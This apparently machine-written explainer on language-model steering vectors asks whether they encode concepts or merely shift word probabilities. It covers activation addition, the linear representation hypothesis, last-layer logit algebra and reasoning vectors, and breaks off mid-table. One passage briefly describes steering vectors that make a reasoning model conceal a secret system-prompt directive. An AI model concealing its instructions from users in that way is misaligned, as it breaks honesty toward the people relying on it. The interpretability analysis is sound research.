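# Do steering vectors capture concepts or only shift word preferences?

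## What is a steering vector, and what are the two ways of reading it?

A steering vector is a list of numbers that a researcher adds to a language model's internal activations while the model is running, to change the text it produces. The model's weights, the numbers it learned in training, do not change. Researchers have built steering vectors for topics, positive or negative sentiment, toxicity and the tendency to refuse requests. Many of them work, and making one takes little effort, sometimes only two short prompts and a few minutes.

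Why steering vectors work is less clear. On one account, the model has an internal representation of a concept, such as weddings, and the vector strengthens it. On another, the vector raises the probability of "wedding", "bride" and related words, and the rest of the text follows from those words once the model has written them. Either way, the output is about weddings. The difference matters because people try to steer models towards honesty or away from harmful conduct, and they also cite successful steering as evidence about what a model represents. A vector that only raised the probability of words honest people use would be a poor safeguard, and its success would not be evidence that the model represents honesty.

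### From tokens to logits

A language model reads and writes tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. It first converts each token into a vector, which then passes through a stack of layers. Each layer has two parts: attention heads, which move information between token positions, and a multilayer perceptron (MLP), a small network that works on each position separately. Each part computes something from the vector and adds the result back to it. This running vector is called the residual stream. GPT-2-XL, a 2019 model from OpenAI with 1.5 billion parameters, has 48 layers and a residual stream of 1,600 dimensions. Because the layers only add to the stream, a vector inserted at one layer carries forward to all later ones. *Creating Steering Vectors via Input Optimisation* (2026) identifies this property as the one that makes steering possible.

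At the end of the stack the model has to produce a next token. It multiplies the final vector u by the unembedding matrix, which holds one row w_t for every token t in the vocabulary. Each product is a single number, the logit of that token:

logit(t) = w_t · u

The softmax function then turns the logits into probabilities by exponentiating each one and dividing by the sum of the results. Raising one token's logit by 1 and leaving the others alone multiplies the odds of that token by about 2.7. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) measures the effect of a steering vector by running the same prompt with and without it and comparing the two sets of logits.

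The row w_t has as many entries as the residual stream, so it also marks a direction in that space, the output direction of token t. Moving the final vector in that direction raises the token's logit. A researcher can also apply the same matrix to a vector from an earlier layer, to see which tokens that vector would favour if the remaining layers did not exist. This method, called the logit lens, works on steering vectors as well as on activations. *Selective Disclosure of Hidden Directives in Reasoning Models* (2026) applies it to two vectors for hiding a secret instruction. Before about layer 30, the top tokens are incoherent. From there on, they include ".system", the word "instructions" and Chinese tokens for "strictly follow", which seem more related to obeying the system prompt (the operator's standing instructions) than to the secret itself.

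### Making and adding the vector

Let h be the residual stream at some layer and position. Steering replaces it with

h′ = h + αv

where v is the steering vector and α is the coefficient, which sets the strength. The model then runs on from h′ as usual. The term "steering vector" goes back to experiments on the smallest GPT-2, which *Harnessing the Latent Space* (2026) describes. There the vector came out of an optimisation: the researchers searched for a v that made the model reproduce a given sentence. They also averaged the vectors for positive Yelp reviews, subtracted the average for negative ones, and used the difference to shift sentiment.

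Most later work skips the optimisation and takes v straight from the model's activations. The usual estimator, which *High-Dimensional Random Projection for Activation Steering in Language Models* (2026) sets out, is the difference in means:

v = (mean of h over D₊) − (mean of h over D₋)

Here D₊ is a set of prompts that express the concept and D₋ is a comparable set that does not. Whatever the two sets share should cancel, but anything else that differs between them on average stays in the vector, intended or not. Activation addition is the smallest case, using one prompt from each set and no training. Contrastive activation addition averages over many pairs, which gives more robust vectors according to *From Weights to Activations* (2026).

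### The GPT-2-XL experiments

Turner, Thiergart and colleagues (2023), in *Steering Language Models with Activation Engineering*, introduced activation addition and tried it first on GPT-2-XL. Their best-known vector is "Love" minus "Hate". To make it, they ran the model on each word, recorded the residual stream just before layer 6, subtracted the "Hate" recording from the "Love" one, and multiplied the difference by 5. They then gave the model the prompt "I hate you because" and added the result before layer 6. GPT-2-XL continued with "you are the most disgusting thing I have ever seen" without the vector and "you are so beautiful and I want to be with you forever" with it. The team chose that pair from thirty tries, and chose most of the other examples from three. Adding "Anger" minus "Calm" at layer 20 made the model continue "I think you're" with a run of insults. With a vector that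 contrasted an Eiffel Tower in Rome with one in France, the model wrote that sightseers went to the Vatican.

The position where the vector is added matters. A prompt yields one activation vector per token, so the steering vector here is a short row of vectors, which the team added from the start of the user's prompt. GPT-2 splits "Hate" into "H" and "ate", so they padded "Love" with a space to match its length and added the row to the activations at "I" and "hate". They added nothing at "because", the position that produces the next word, so the vector could affect that position only through attention heads in later layers. Some other methods add one vector at every position, including the one from which the model computes the next word.

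To measure the effect of steering, the team made a wedding vector by subtracting the activations for a blank space from those for "weddings". They added it before layer 16 with a coefficient of 1 and computed perplexity, which is low when a model gives high probability to a text, on 300,000 web documents, half of which contained wedding words. The vector lowered perplexity on wedding-related sentences and left it about the same on unrelated ones. The model also kept its general knowledge, with the right answers to factual fill-in questions appearing among its top guesses about as often as before.

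They then measured how the probabilities of single tokens changed across 500 of these documents. "Bride" had the largest average gain, becoming about five times as probable. Next came "br" (GPT-2's first piece of "bridal"), "wedding", "weddings" and "married", which became 2.4 to 3.1 times as probable. Two unrelated tokens, "OG" and "08", were also among the largest gainers. The tokens that lost most had no common theme, and their changes were smaller. The largest drop was about 30 per cent, for "Image". On the prompt "I'm excited because I'm going to a", "wedding" accounted for nearly all of the change. It contributed 0.78 to the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far the steered probabilities had moved from the normal ones, while the next largest contribution, from "br", was 0.02.

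Adding the vector at layer 6 raised the share of completions containing a wedding word from about 2 per cent to more than 90 per cent. But in a separate test on sentences about weddings and about shipping, adding it before layer 9, including at layer 6, markedly raised perplexity on the shipping sentences. The team attributed this to early additions making the model produce wedding words at the expense of everything else. Adding the vector at layers 10 to 17 improved perplexity on the wedding sentences without markedly raising it on the shipping ones.

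An internal representation of weddings in GPT-2-XL would explain all of this, but a vector that only made a dozen words more likely would explain most of it. Once a model has written "wedding", it will keep writing about weddings without the vector, so even a long, coherent passage is weak evidence of anything beyond a shift in word preferences.

The experiments rule out some more mundane explanations. A random vector of the same length as "Anger" minus "Calm" (coefficient 1) hardly changed the character of the text, even though it changed the next-token probabilities more than the anger vector did, so the anger vector's effect was more targeted. The wedding vector also doesn't act like an extra word in the prompt. Putting "weddings" in front of each sentence lowered perplexity on wedding sentences to 0.890 of its normal value, close to the vector's 0.875, but it raised perplexity on unrelated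 sentences to 1.132 of normal, while the vector left it at 0.994. The team also took the raw input vectors for "Anger" and "Calm", before any layer had processed them, and added their difference at layer 20. The completions were hardly angrier than usual, so the first twenty layers must add something that the raw input vectors lack. These tests all concern the model's input words, so they have little bearing on whether the vector works by making certain output words more likely.

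Turner and colleagues drew the stronger conclusion. They argued that steering shows that the model uses the information in its activations, "at least in the limited set of contexts examined". A linear probe, a simple classifier that predicts some property of a text from the activations, can only show that the information is there.

### Early doubts

Both readers and the team itself raised doubts. The sharpest concerned a variant in which the researchers added a "wedding" vector at the end of the prompt "I went up to my friend and said", at the position that produces the next word. The five most probable next tokens became "party", "ceremony", "dress", "with" and "photographer". None of these makes sense after "said", but a reader pointed out that they do after "wedding", as in "wedding party" or "wedding dress". The vector may therefore have carried over the model's prediction of what follows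 the word "wedding", which the model then output in the wrong place.

This is a very pure case of word-favouring, but an unrepresentative one. The team excluded directly altered positions from its measurements, and when it added the vector at the front of the prompt, the completions stayed coherent and had only slightly fewer wedding words (0.70 per completion against 0.87, at a lower coefficient).

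The authors also spent about an hour trying to find a vector for speaking French, without success. One attempt, "Je m'appelle" minus "My name is", produced English sentences in which an "appelle" is a mare and an "appell" is a donkey. A reader later had more success with the smallest GPT-2 by combining 56 additions from sentences that begin in English and end in French. The output started to look like French, though not good French, which the model couldn't write even without steering. The first failure may therefore reflect a poor choice of prompts, but it still shows how easily a vector can carry over some of the wording of its source text and miss the intended concept.

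Adding "Love" without subtracting "Hate" also failed, as the model called people jerks, and the Eiffel Tower and anger vectors did not work on the larger Llama-13B. Asked how promising the method was, one author said it might allow only "superficial stylistic edits" at worst and control over a model's priorities at best, and that he did not know which was right. The team also cautioned that GPT-2-XL may not contain a "wedding" direction. They had observed only that certain additions reliably make the text seem more about weddings to a human reader.

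### Two meanings of "feature"

People who think a steering vector captures a concept often call it a "feature" of the model. The word has two common senses, and a vector can be a feature in one sense but not the other.

In the first sense, a feature is a direction in activation space that the model uses to represent some property of its input. Lee, Canby and colleagues (2026), in *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, trace the current popularity of this idea to a 2022 paper by Nelson Elhage and colleagues, and they complain that researchers often conflate two claims. The first, about formation, is that the property is present in the activations and a linear probe can find it. The second, about use, is that later computation draws on it. A probe can establish the first claim but gives little evidence for the second. Probe results also depend on which property is tested. A model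 that had learned the board game Othello represented the board in terms that the researchers had not thought of at first. Probes for black and white stones reached only 62 to 75 per cent accuracy, while probes for "my stone" and "your stone" reached 99 per cent.

In the second sense, a feature is a direction found by a sparse autoencoder, a separate network that learns to rebuild a model's activations as sums of a few directions from a large learned dictionary. Researchers label each feature by looking at the texts on which it is active. For example, Anthropic found a Golden Gate Bridge feature in Claude 3 Sonnet, and turning it up made the model write about the bridge. But autoencoders also find features such as "words beginning with w", and matching a steering vector to one of those would hardly show that the vector captures a concept. A direction's presence in the dictionary also doesn't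 show that the model uses it, which has to be tested separately.

### Concepts as pairs of words

The theory behind steering vectors is the linear representation hypothesis, the idea that models represent high-level concepts as directions. *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* (2026) treats it as a family of hypotheses. The version with the most developed mathematics is in Park, Choe and Veitch's *The Linear Representation Hypothesis and the Geometry of Large Language Models* (2023). They noticed that "linear" had been used in three senses. It could mean that all examples of a concept differ along one shared direction, that a linear probe can measure the concept, or that adding a vector can change it. They proved that the three are equivalent under certain assumptions.

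A concept, for them, is anything that can vary while the rest stays fixed, and they specify it by pairs of output words. The concept male⇒female is the set of pairs ("man", "woman"), ("king", "queen") and so on. Write λ(x) for the final vector that the model computes from a context x, and γ(y) for the output direction of word y. Then

P(y | x) ∝ exp(λ(x) · γ(y))

which is the unembedding step followed by softmax. The concept has a linear representation if γ("queen") − γ("king"), γ("woman") − γ("man") and the other differences all point the same way, along some direction γ̄. It follows that the log-odds of "queen" against "king" are proportional to λ · γ̄. To steer, one adds a multiple of

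λ̄ = Cov(γ)⁻¹ γ̄

where Cov(γ) is the covariance of the output directions over the whole vocabulary. This correction is there to protect unrelated concepts. Adding λ̄ for male⇒female should favour "queen" over "king" and leave the choice between French and English alone.

Park and colleagues tried this on 27 concepts in the 7-billion-parameter LLaMA-2. For all but one (thing⇒part), the word pairs lined up with the concept's direction better than random pairs did. After "Long live the", the male⇒female vector made "queen" the most likely next word, and at the highest coefficient "king" was no longer in the top five. The vector did not change the odds of "King" relative to "king".

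λ̄ comes entirely from the unembedding matrix, so computing it does not require running the model on any text. The best-developed version of the hypothesis therefore ties concepts to tokens from the start, and at the last layer a vector that satisfies it is both a concept vector and a pattern of word scores.

The reliance on word pairs also limits what the theory covers. *Toward a Flexible Framework for Linear Representation Hypothesis Using Maximum Likelihood Estimation* (2025) argues that a concept like truthfulness corresponds to no particular pair of tokens, and that one pair can fit several concepts, as "king" and "queen" differ both in sex and as chess pieces. *The Geometry of Categorical and Hierarchical Concepts in Large Language Models* (Park, Choe and colleagues, 2025) extends the framework to concepts without a natural opposite, such as whether a text is about an animal. A more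 serious limit is that the proofs apply only to the vector just before the unembedding, and the 2023 paper states that it does not address intermediate layers. Yet Lee and colleagues point out that, in repeated experiments, probing and steering work best around the middle of the network; in one 28-layer model the best layer was the 15th. Nobody has a good explanation for this, and until someone does, the theorem gives no reason to think that a vector at layer 15 represents a concept.

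### The two readings and what they predict

Every steering vector that works must change the logits, because the model affects its output only through them. The disagreement is therefore about how the vector makes some tokens more likely, and whether a list of those tokens adequately describes what the vector does.

On the concept reading, v matches a representation of a concept that the model uses. This requires both claims above to be true: the activations move along v when the concept is present in the text, and later layers use that direction to compute the output. Adding v then has roughly the same effect as a real occurrence of the concept, and which words become more likely depends on the context. *From Weights to Activations* assumes this reading in its description of the method, where step two is to compute a vector that "captures this concept's direction in activation space".

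On the token reading, v works mainly by making particular tokens or formats more likely, such as a set of topic words or the answer letter A. It boosts much the same tokens in any context, and the rest of the text follows from those tokens. *Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed* (2026) comes close to this view, since its condition for successful steering is that the vector's projection through the unembedding matrix gives high weight to the target token. Across five models, a logit-lens score based on that principle correlated at 0.86 to 0.91 with how steerable a concept was. *Towards Understanding Steering Strength* (2026) gives a simplified model in which steering is exactly a linear shift of the logits.

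Several controls can pull the readings apart. Two of them need a formula. Out-projection removes from v its part along a chosen output direction and steers with the rest, v − (v · ŵ)ŵ, where ŵ is the output direction scaled to length 1. Directional ablation adds nothing. It removes the direction from the model's own activations, which become h − (h · v̂)v̂, with v̂ the steering vector scaled to length 1. (A variant sets that component to its average instead of zero.)

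| Control | Prediction of the concept reading | Prediction of the token reading |
|---|---|---|
| Random vector of the same length | No comparable effect | No comparable effect |
| Logit lens on the vector | The top tokens may be obscure, and the vector steers anyway | The top tokens match the words that steering adds, and they forecast its success |
| Out-projection | Most of the effect survives | Most of the effect disappears |
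| New answer format or language | The effect carries over | The effect stays with the letters or wording of the training examples |
| Reversed sign | The behaviour weakens or turns into its opposite | The favoured tokens become rarer; the behaviour need not reverse |
| Directional ablation | The model loses some of the behaviour or ability | The model loses some wording at most |
| Tracing the effect through later layers | Attention heads and MLPs respond to the vector and do much of the work | Most of the effect runs straight along the residual stream to the unembedding matrix |
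| Vectors from different examples of one concept | They act alike | They act alike only where the examples share words or formats |
| Asking the model whether it notices anything | It can sometimes detect the addition before writing a related word | It produces the favoured word, and any "detection" follows from that |

Some controls are more informative than others. Comparing a steering vector with a random one only shows that the direction matters, which both sides accept. Getting the opposite behavior by reversing the vector's sign is also weaker evidence than it seems, because near the output −αv lowers the same logits that αv raises, and text with fewer hostile words can seem kind. *Causality ≠ Invariance* (2026) has a good control for answer formats. It extracts vectors for the same concept from open-ended English prompts, French prompts and multiple-choice prompts, then tests each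 on a task unlike any of them. A vector for an abstract relation should work regardless of which prompts it came from.

Adding a steering vector shows what the model can respond to, which may include activations that never occur on their own. For example, at a coefficient of 10, the "Anger" minus "Calm" vector was nearly ten times as long as the activations it was added to. Directional ablation deletes a direction instead, which shows whether the model normally relies on it. If the deletion has no effect, the result is ambiguous, because the model may also hold the same concept in other directions.

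The right reading of a steering vector can also depend on the layer. At the last layer only the unembedding matrix remains, so the token reading is true almost by construction. Twenty layers earlier, the same vector may favour no recognisable words, and its effect may depend on all the layers that follow. This may well be true of the vectors for hiding a secret instruction, whose top tokens are meaningless before layer 30 and "strictly follow" afterwards. Lee and colleagues insist that any claim about a linear representation name the model, the layer, the property and the data, and a claim that a steering vector captures a concept needs to name them too.

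## When does a steering vector only raise the scores of certain words?

After the last layer, a steering vector can only raise and lower the scores of tokens. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* writes the steered logits as the unembedding matrix times the steered final vector, and expanding that product proves the point. Let u be the final vector for some prompt and W the unembedding matrix, whose rows are the output directions. Adding αv gives

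W(u + αv) = Wu + αWv

The first term is the model's ordinary logits. The second depends on the vector, the coefficient and the matrix, but not on the prompt, so the logit of token t always changes by α(w_t · v), and the odds of token a against token b are always multiplied by exp(α(w_a − w_b) · v). The logit lens also computes Wv, so at this layer it shows the vector's full effect on the logits, up to the coefficient α.

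A toy model has only two tokens, A and B, with output directions (1, 0) and (0, 1). If a prompt produces the final state (1, 1), both tokens have a logit of 1 and a probability of 50 per cent. Adding the vector v = (2, 0) with a coefficient of 1 moves the state to (3, 1) and raises A's probability to e³/(e³ + e¹), or 88 per cent. If a second prompt produces the state (0, 4), A starts at 1.8 per cent and the same vector raises it to 12 per cent. The vector multiplies the odds of A by e² (about 7.4) in both cases, but A becomes the likely choice only on the first prompt. A constant shift in the logits can therefore have a large effect at a few positions and very little elsewhere.

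Most real models rescale the final state to a standard size just before the unembedding. The steering vector still shifts the output towards the same tokens, but the size of the shift varies with the prompt. If the toy model divides each state by the root mean square of its entries, the vector raises the probability of A from 50 to 71 per cent on the first prompt. The gap between the two logits moves by 0.89 on that prompt and by 0.78 on the second, compared with 2 on both without rescaling.

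The same vector can do much more if at least one layer runs after it is added. Suppose the toy model has a last layer with a single MLP unit, which outputs zero unless the two entries of the state sum to more than 3, and otherwise adds three times the excess to the second entry. Adding v before this layer moves (1, 1) to (3, 1), which switches the unit on, and the state ends up at (3, 4). A's probability falls from 50 to 27 per cent. On a prompt with the state (−1, 1), the unit stays off and the vector raises A from 12 to 50 per cent. Wv is the same for both prompts, so it can't predict this difference. Attention in the remaining layers also lets later positions use the altered activation. No attention follows the last layer, so a vector added there can affect the rest of an answer only by changing which token the model picks next.

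### One fixed list of scores

In *Frustratingly Simple Black-Box Adaptation of Language Models via Logit Bias*, Cohen, Samanta and colleagues (2026) learned a list δ, with one number for each token in the vocabulary, instead of using a steering vector. They add δ to the logits ℓ at every step, so the model samples from softmax(ℓ + δ). Last-layer steering is the special case δ = αWv, if one ignores the rescaling.

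They also worked out when such a list would be as good as any other correction. Let Z(prefix, y) be the average of exp(reward/τ) over the completions that follow if the model picks token y after a given prefix, where τ sets the penalty for straying from the original model. The best correction to the logits is log Z. A fixed list can match it only if

log Z(prefix, y) = δ(y) + c(prefix)

which means that the advantage of one token over another must be the same everywhere. That is roughly true of tokens that end an answer cleanly, and plainly false of the digits 7 and 8.

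The results on MATH, a benchmark of competition problems, fit the theory. The learned list increased the accuracy of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct from 30.3 to 33.1 per cent. It raised the scores of mathematical delimiters, phrases that open a solution, digits and a stop string, and it discouraged restating the question. Reinforcement learning with small weight adapters did better. Cohen and colleagues conclude that a fixed list can improve the presentation of a solution but cannot supply the reasoning. A last-layer steering vector for mathematics would therefore probably improve accuracy by a few percentage points.

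### Training vectors to reason

Steering vectors for mathematics have come mostly from reinforcement learning. The model writes several solutions to each problem, a program checks the answers, and training makes the solutions that scored above average more likely. In *Steering LLM Reasoning Through Bias-Only Adaptation*, Sinii, Gorbatovski and colleagues (2025) froze every weight and trained only one vector per layer. They used four models from the Qwen and Llama families and two datasets, MATH and the easier GSM8K. Models with the vectors scored at most seven percentage points below fully trained ones and sometimes beat them. On GSM8K, the vectors raised Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct's score from 66 to 87 per cent, the same as full training.

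Sinii and colleagues took this as evidence that the models already had the reasoning skills and only needed them amplified. But some of the gain must have come from learning the answer format. A solution was rewarded only if the correct answer was inside a LaTeX box, and Qwen2.5-1.5B started at 0.63 per cent on grade-school word problems, which looks more like a failure to write the box than a failure at arithmetic. Their logit-lens readings of the Llama model were suggestive. "Because" and "therefore" ranked near the top at layer 30, "correctness" and "precision" at layer 17, and programming terms and personal names at layer 2. They warned that the lens misses whatever later layers do to the vector. And since all the vectors were trained together, the results could not show what each layer contributed.

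Sinii, Balagansky and colleagues (2026), in *Small Vectors, Big Effects*, therefore trained a vector at one layer at a time, covering every layer of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and of Qwen2.5-Math-7B, which had already had extra training on mathematical text. They started each vector at zero, kept the rest of the model fixed, and trained on the DeepScaleR collection of mathematics problems. They tested each vector on six benchmarks: the 2024 and 2025 AIME, the 2023 AMC, MATH-500, Minerva Math and OlympiadBench. The main results use sampling at temperature 1, where the model draws each token at random according to its probabilities. An appendix repeats the tests with greedy decoding, where the model always takes the most probable token.

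| Mean accuracy on six benchmarks (%) | Qwen, sampling | Qwen, greedy | Llama, sampling | Llama, greedy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No steering | 14.3 | 24.8 | 11.7 | 21.5 |
| Vector at the last layer | 29.4 | 38.7 | 14.7 | 21.6 |
| Vector at the penultimate layer | 36.9 | 39.6 | 20.1 | 23.1 |
| Vector at the best single layer | 40.1 | 43.9 | 24.7 | 26.6 |
| Full training | 43.8 | 46.0 | 26.4 | 28.4 |

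The algebra above shows that a last-layer vector can only adjust token scores. In Qwen, this vector closed just over half the gap between the untrained and the fully trained model.

### The word "To"

Sinii and colleagues first applied the logit lens to the last-layer Qwen vector. The best match was "To", with a cosine similarity of 0.37 between the vector and that token's output direction. Several other top tokens were variants of the same word. When they measured how the vector changed next-token probabilities on 1,000 problems, the largest increases were again for "To", concentrated at the first token of the answer. The vector raises the score of "To" at every position, but at most positions the word is so unlikely that the increase makes no difference, as with the second prompt in the toy example. At the start of a solution, "To" is a natural choice ("To find the area, ...").

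In the decisive experiment, the team removed the vector, put "To" at the start of the answer, and let the unmodified model continue. Accuracy rose by 10 to 11 points with both sampling and greedy decoding, about 75 per cent of the vector's gain. A last-layer vector trained on a second dataset, open-s1, also favoured "To" at the first position.

Llama showed the same pattern more weakly. Its last-layer vector closed only a fifth of the gap, and no token aligned with it by more than 0.12. The tokens most aligned with it were forms of "final" and "Step", and it mainly made "Step" more likely as the first word of the output. Starting the answer with "Step" helped the unmodified model under both kinds of decoding, and under greedy decoding it helped more than the vector did. Sinii and colleagues suggest that the vector disturbs later steps because it stays active after the first word.

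The last-layer vector raised Llama's accuracy by 3 points under sampling but by only 0.1 under greedy decoding. Switching the unsteered model from sampling to greedy decoding raised accuracy by almost 10 points, so much of the vector's effect on Llama may have come from making its choices less random. This can't explain the Qwen result, where the vector raised accuracy by about 14 points even under greedy decoding.

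### One layer earlier

Moving the vector back one layer makes it pass through a single block, which consists of attention and an MLP. In Qwen, this raised accuracy under sampling from 29.4 to 36.9 per cent. To find out which part of the block was responsible, Sinii and colleagues inserted the trained penultimate vector at different points. When they inserted it after the whole block, it did about as well as the vector trained for the last layer, so some of its effect comes from changing the token scores directly. When they inserted it between the attention heads and the MLP, it kept over half its gain.

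The rest came through attention, but depended little on which positions the model attended to. An attention head gives each earlier position a weight, then uses those weights to add up information from the positions, called values. Feeding the vector into the values of one head recovered the whole missing gain, while feeding it into the part that sets the weights had little effect. Because the weights always sum to 1, adding the same vector to every value adds the same amount to the result, however the head distributes its attention. The head therefore passes on a transformed copy of the vector, which a researcher could instead add after attention. When the team trained a vector at that point, it reached 38.8 per cent.

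So the difference from last-layer steering is mostly the MLP, and an MLP's output depends on context. The penultimate vector still raised the score of "To" at the start. It also replaced "solution" with "calculations" in one example, possibly keeping the model from ending too soon, and raised the scores of newlines and the markers that open Python comments. These effects are still easiest to describe as word preferences, but they vary with the surrounding text, and αWv cannot produce that variation.

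It is less certain how much this context-sensitivity helps. The penultimate-layer Qwen vector beat the last-layer one by 7.5 points under sampling but by only 0.9 under greedy decoding. Sinii and colleagues suggest that single vectors do worse than training all layers together because they cannot reduce the randomness of the model's choices enough. The penultimate-layer vector may simply reduce that randomness more than the last-layer one does. In Llama, about 70 per cent of the gain came through the MLP, and no single attention head accounted for the rest.

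### Do earlier vectors turn into the last one?

In Qwen, the token reading doesn't seem to cover every layer, because most of the shift that earlier vectors produce at the unembedding matrix differs from the last-layer vector's push towards "To". Sinii and colleagues recorded how each vector had shifted the residual stream by the final layer, and compared the average shifts. The shifts from all the earlier layers resembled one another, with cosine similarities of at least 0.75, but their similarity to the shift from the last-layer vector was only about 0.21. Two random directions in a space this large would have a similarity of about 0.02, so the earlier and last-layer shifts do overlap, and the shared part may well include "To".

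The vectors trained for earlier layers also don't turn into those trained for later layers as their effects pass through the model. After one layer, the shift still points in nearly the same direction on every token. Several layers later, it is almost orthogonal to the vector trained for that layer. Orthogonal vectors can have the same effect, and a 2024 post reported more than 800 mutually orthogonal vectors that each made a model write code. Sinii and colleagues tested this at layers 14 and 15 by training new vectors constrained to be orthogonal to the first. Accuracy fell with each additional vector, so the direction itself seems to matter in this setting.

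One measurement is partly consistent with the view that steering vectors only raise the scores of certain words. A vector that produced exactly the same final shift at every token would just add a fixed list of scores, no matter how early the layer where it was added. For the vectors from layers 14 and 16, two of the best, the shift at a given token has an average cosine similarity of about 0.7 with the mean shift. Squaring 0.7 suggests that roughly half of the final shift is constant and half depends on context. Nobody has tested how much the constant half alone would improve accuracy.

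In the transfer experiments, the vectors' effect also depended somewhat on format. Vectors trained at every layer of the plain Llama-3.1-8B raised the Instruct version's accuracy from 3.3 to 17.0 per cent when both models used the same chat template, the fixed wording that surrounds each problem. When the Instruct model used the study's other template, the same vectors barely changed its accuracy, which went from 11.8 to 11.7 per cent. A vector that strengthened a general capacity for careful reasoning should not depend so heavily on the template.

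### How one word can change a whole solution

In *Base Models Can Reason By Taking a Cue From Training Data*, Wang, Dravid and colleagues (2026) tested other models and found effects larger than the 10-point gain from "To". They fixed the first two tokens of the answer and let the model write the rest. For Olmo-3-7B, whose training data are public, they chose the opening after which repeated answers to the same problem agreed most often. It was a full stop with a blank line, followed by "Okay". This opening raised accuracy on MATH-500 from 42 to 78 per cent, while a version of the model trained by reinforcement learning scored 75. With ten random openings, accuracy was between 27 and 47 per cent.

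Reinforcement learning also worked partly by changing how responses open. It raised the probability that Olmo would start with this cue from 0.14 to 0.65. Given the same preceding text, the trained and untrained models differed most over the first two tokens and only a little after that. A last-layer vector that learns to promote "To" therefore crudely reproduces part of what full training does.

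The effect of an opening word depends less on its meaning than on the training documents it appeared in. "Okay" opens 83 per cent of the synthetic reasoning examples in part of Olmo's training data. Wang and colleagues replaced "okay" with "chicken" throughout that data and repeated this stage of training. Before the change, answers starting with "Chicken" scored 2.4 per cent on MATH-500. Afterwards they scored 37.2 per cent, nearly the same as answers starting with "Okay" in the same model. The retrained model still used "chicken" for the bird in other contexts. The opening word evidently signals what kind of document is coming. "Okay" made the model's activations more like those for reasoning examples, while "To" made them more like those for textbook mathematics. Phrases about checking the work appeared in 97 per cent of answers starting with "Okay" and only 5 per cent of those starting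 with "To".

The benefit of inserting a word depends on the set-up, the model and the word's position. With a plain prompt and no chat template, Qwen2.5-Math-7B already scored 63 per cent on MATH-500, and starting with "To" added only 2 or 3 points. In the experiments of Sinii and colleagues, which used a chat template and more random sampling, the same model began at 38 per cent, so much of the gain from "To" there probably came from restoring performance that the set-up had suppressed. For the plain Llama-3.1-8B, Wang and colleagues found no opening that helped appreciably, which fits the weak effect of "Step". Olmo scored about 70 per cent when "Okay" was inserted at the start of the first or second paragraph, but inserting it at the third or later gave a lower score than leaving it out. A vector that promotes a word at every position therefore risks lowering the score.

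The opening word also affects the model's reasoning long after the model has written it. In *Beyond the Opening*, Liu, Yan and colleagues (2026) swapped only the first token in solutions by three small reasoning models and kept the next 199 tokens unchanged. In the smallest model, changing "Okay" or "Alright" to "To" cut the remaining reasoning on GSM8K from 1,461 tokens to 419. Accuracy fell by only about 2 points, so the swap had not simply broken the solution. The difference arose at a few later positions where the model attended back to the first token. Blocking attention to it at those positions shrank the gap in length between "First" and "Okay" solutions by 51 to 96 per cent.

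These findings show that a preference for certain words can improve mathematical performance, which answers an obvious objection to the token reading. They also make that reading less dismissive than it sounds. The last-layer vector contains nothing about reasoning, but the word it promotes triggers a way of working that the model already has, and the model keeps attending to that word to sustain it.

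Researchers can test whether a vector works this way by forcing the favoured first word without the vector and measuring how much of the effect returns, as Sinii and colleagues did. If little returns, the effect did not come mainly through the first word. If most of it returns, the conclusion depends on where the vector was added. A vector added after the last layer can only promote words. But one added in the middle of the network might strengthen a representation of careful explanation, which would also make "To" more likely. Forcing "To" might then produce the same careful explanation by another route.

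## Do the words a vector favours explain what it does?

The logit lens lists the words a steering vector favours, and these words often match the concept. Lee, Weber and colleagues (2025), in *Shared Global and Local Geometry of Language Model Embeddings*, applied it to a myopia vector for Llama-3-8B, which makes the model prefer a small reward now to a large one later. The nearest tokens included "simpler", "shorter" and "smaller". A myopia vector from a later layer, with its sign reversed, was closest to "wait" and its variants, and toxicity vectors for GPT-2 were closest to swear words. Even a vector added at an early layer can promote such words directly, because the residual stream carries it forward.

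Both readings can explain these lists. A vector that only promotes "wait" will have "wait" at the top of its list, but a vector that represents patience may too, since text about patience often contains the word.

The list also depends on how researchers build the vector. In *Improving Activation Steering in Language Models with Mean-Centring*, Jorgensen, Cope and colleagues (2023) averaged GPT-2-XL's activations at layer 29 over fantasy, science fiction and sports stories. All three averages had the same top five tokens: "unthinkable", "enormous", "massive", "immense" and "fateful". After the team subtracted the average activation on general text, the fantasy vector favoured "enchanted" and "mystical", and the science fiction vector favoured "humankind" and "interstellar". They subtracted the same vector from all three averages, so the differences between genres must already have been there,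 hidden under a large component that all the activations share. An incoherent list is therefore weak evidence that a vector has no relevant content.

Some vectors give no useful list of favoured words. In *Simple Mechanistic Explanations for Out-Of-Context Reasoning* (2025), a vector from a model fine-tuned to behave safely favoured words for caution in several languages, but the vectors for tasks unrelated to risk were not interpretable. *SV-Detect* (2026), which uses steering vectors to recognise AI-written text, warns that readings from any single layer are noisy and that a token appearing at only one layer is probably an artefact.

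### Rebuilding a vector from its words

A more direct test is to build a new vector that favours the same words and see whether it steers the model as well as the original does. *Function Vectors in Large Language Models* (Todd, Li and colleagues, 2023) introduced this test along with function vectors, which make a model perform a task without worked examples. The paper mainly used GPT-J, which has 6 billion parameters and 28 layers.

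To find the vectors, they gave GPT-J prompts with worked examples whose answers they had shuffled, so that the examples no longer showed the task. They then replaced the output of one attention head with its average output on correct examples, and measured how much the probability of the right answer rose. They chose the ten heads with the largest effect across many tasks. The function vector for a task is the sum of those heads' average outputs on correct examples of it. Adding it at layer 9, at the last token of a prompt with no examples, raised mean accuracy on six tasks from 5.5 to 57.5 per cent. (The team tested only words that GPT-J handled correctly when it had ten examples.)

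Most vectors favoured words of the right type. The top tokens were "Moscow", "Bangkok" and "Paris" for naming capitals, "received", "changed" and "killed" for the past tense, and "cards" and "stocks" for plurals. The French translation vector gave nonsense. The antonym vector gave "lesser", "counterpart", "wrong" and "negate", which suggest opposites but are unlikely to be the answers.

A vector that promotes every capital equally could still make GPT-J answer "Paris" for France. The vector doesn't favour Paris over other capitals, but GPT-J may already rank Paris above them after "France", with a comma or some common word ranked higher. Promoting all the capitals together could then be enough to put Paris first. The test has to rule out this version of the token reading.

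Todd and colleagues passed each function vector through the final layer's decoding step to get a probability for every token. They kept the 100 most probable tokens and searched for a new vector that decoded to the same probabilities for those tokens. They also built a vector that matched the probabilities for all 50,000 or so tokens in the vocabulary.

| Accuracy without examples (%) | Original vector | Rebuilt from top 100 tokens | Rebuilt from all tokens |
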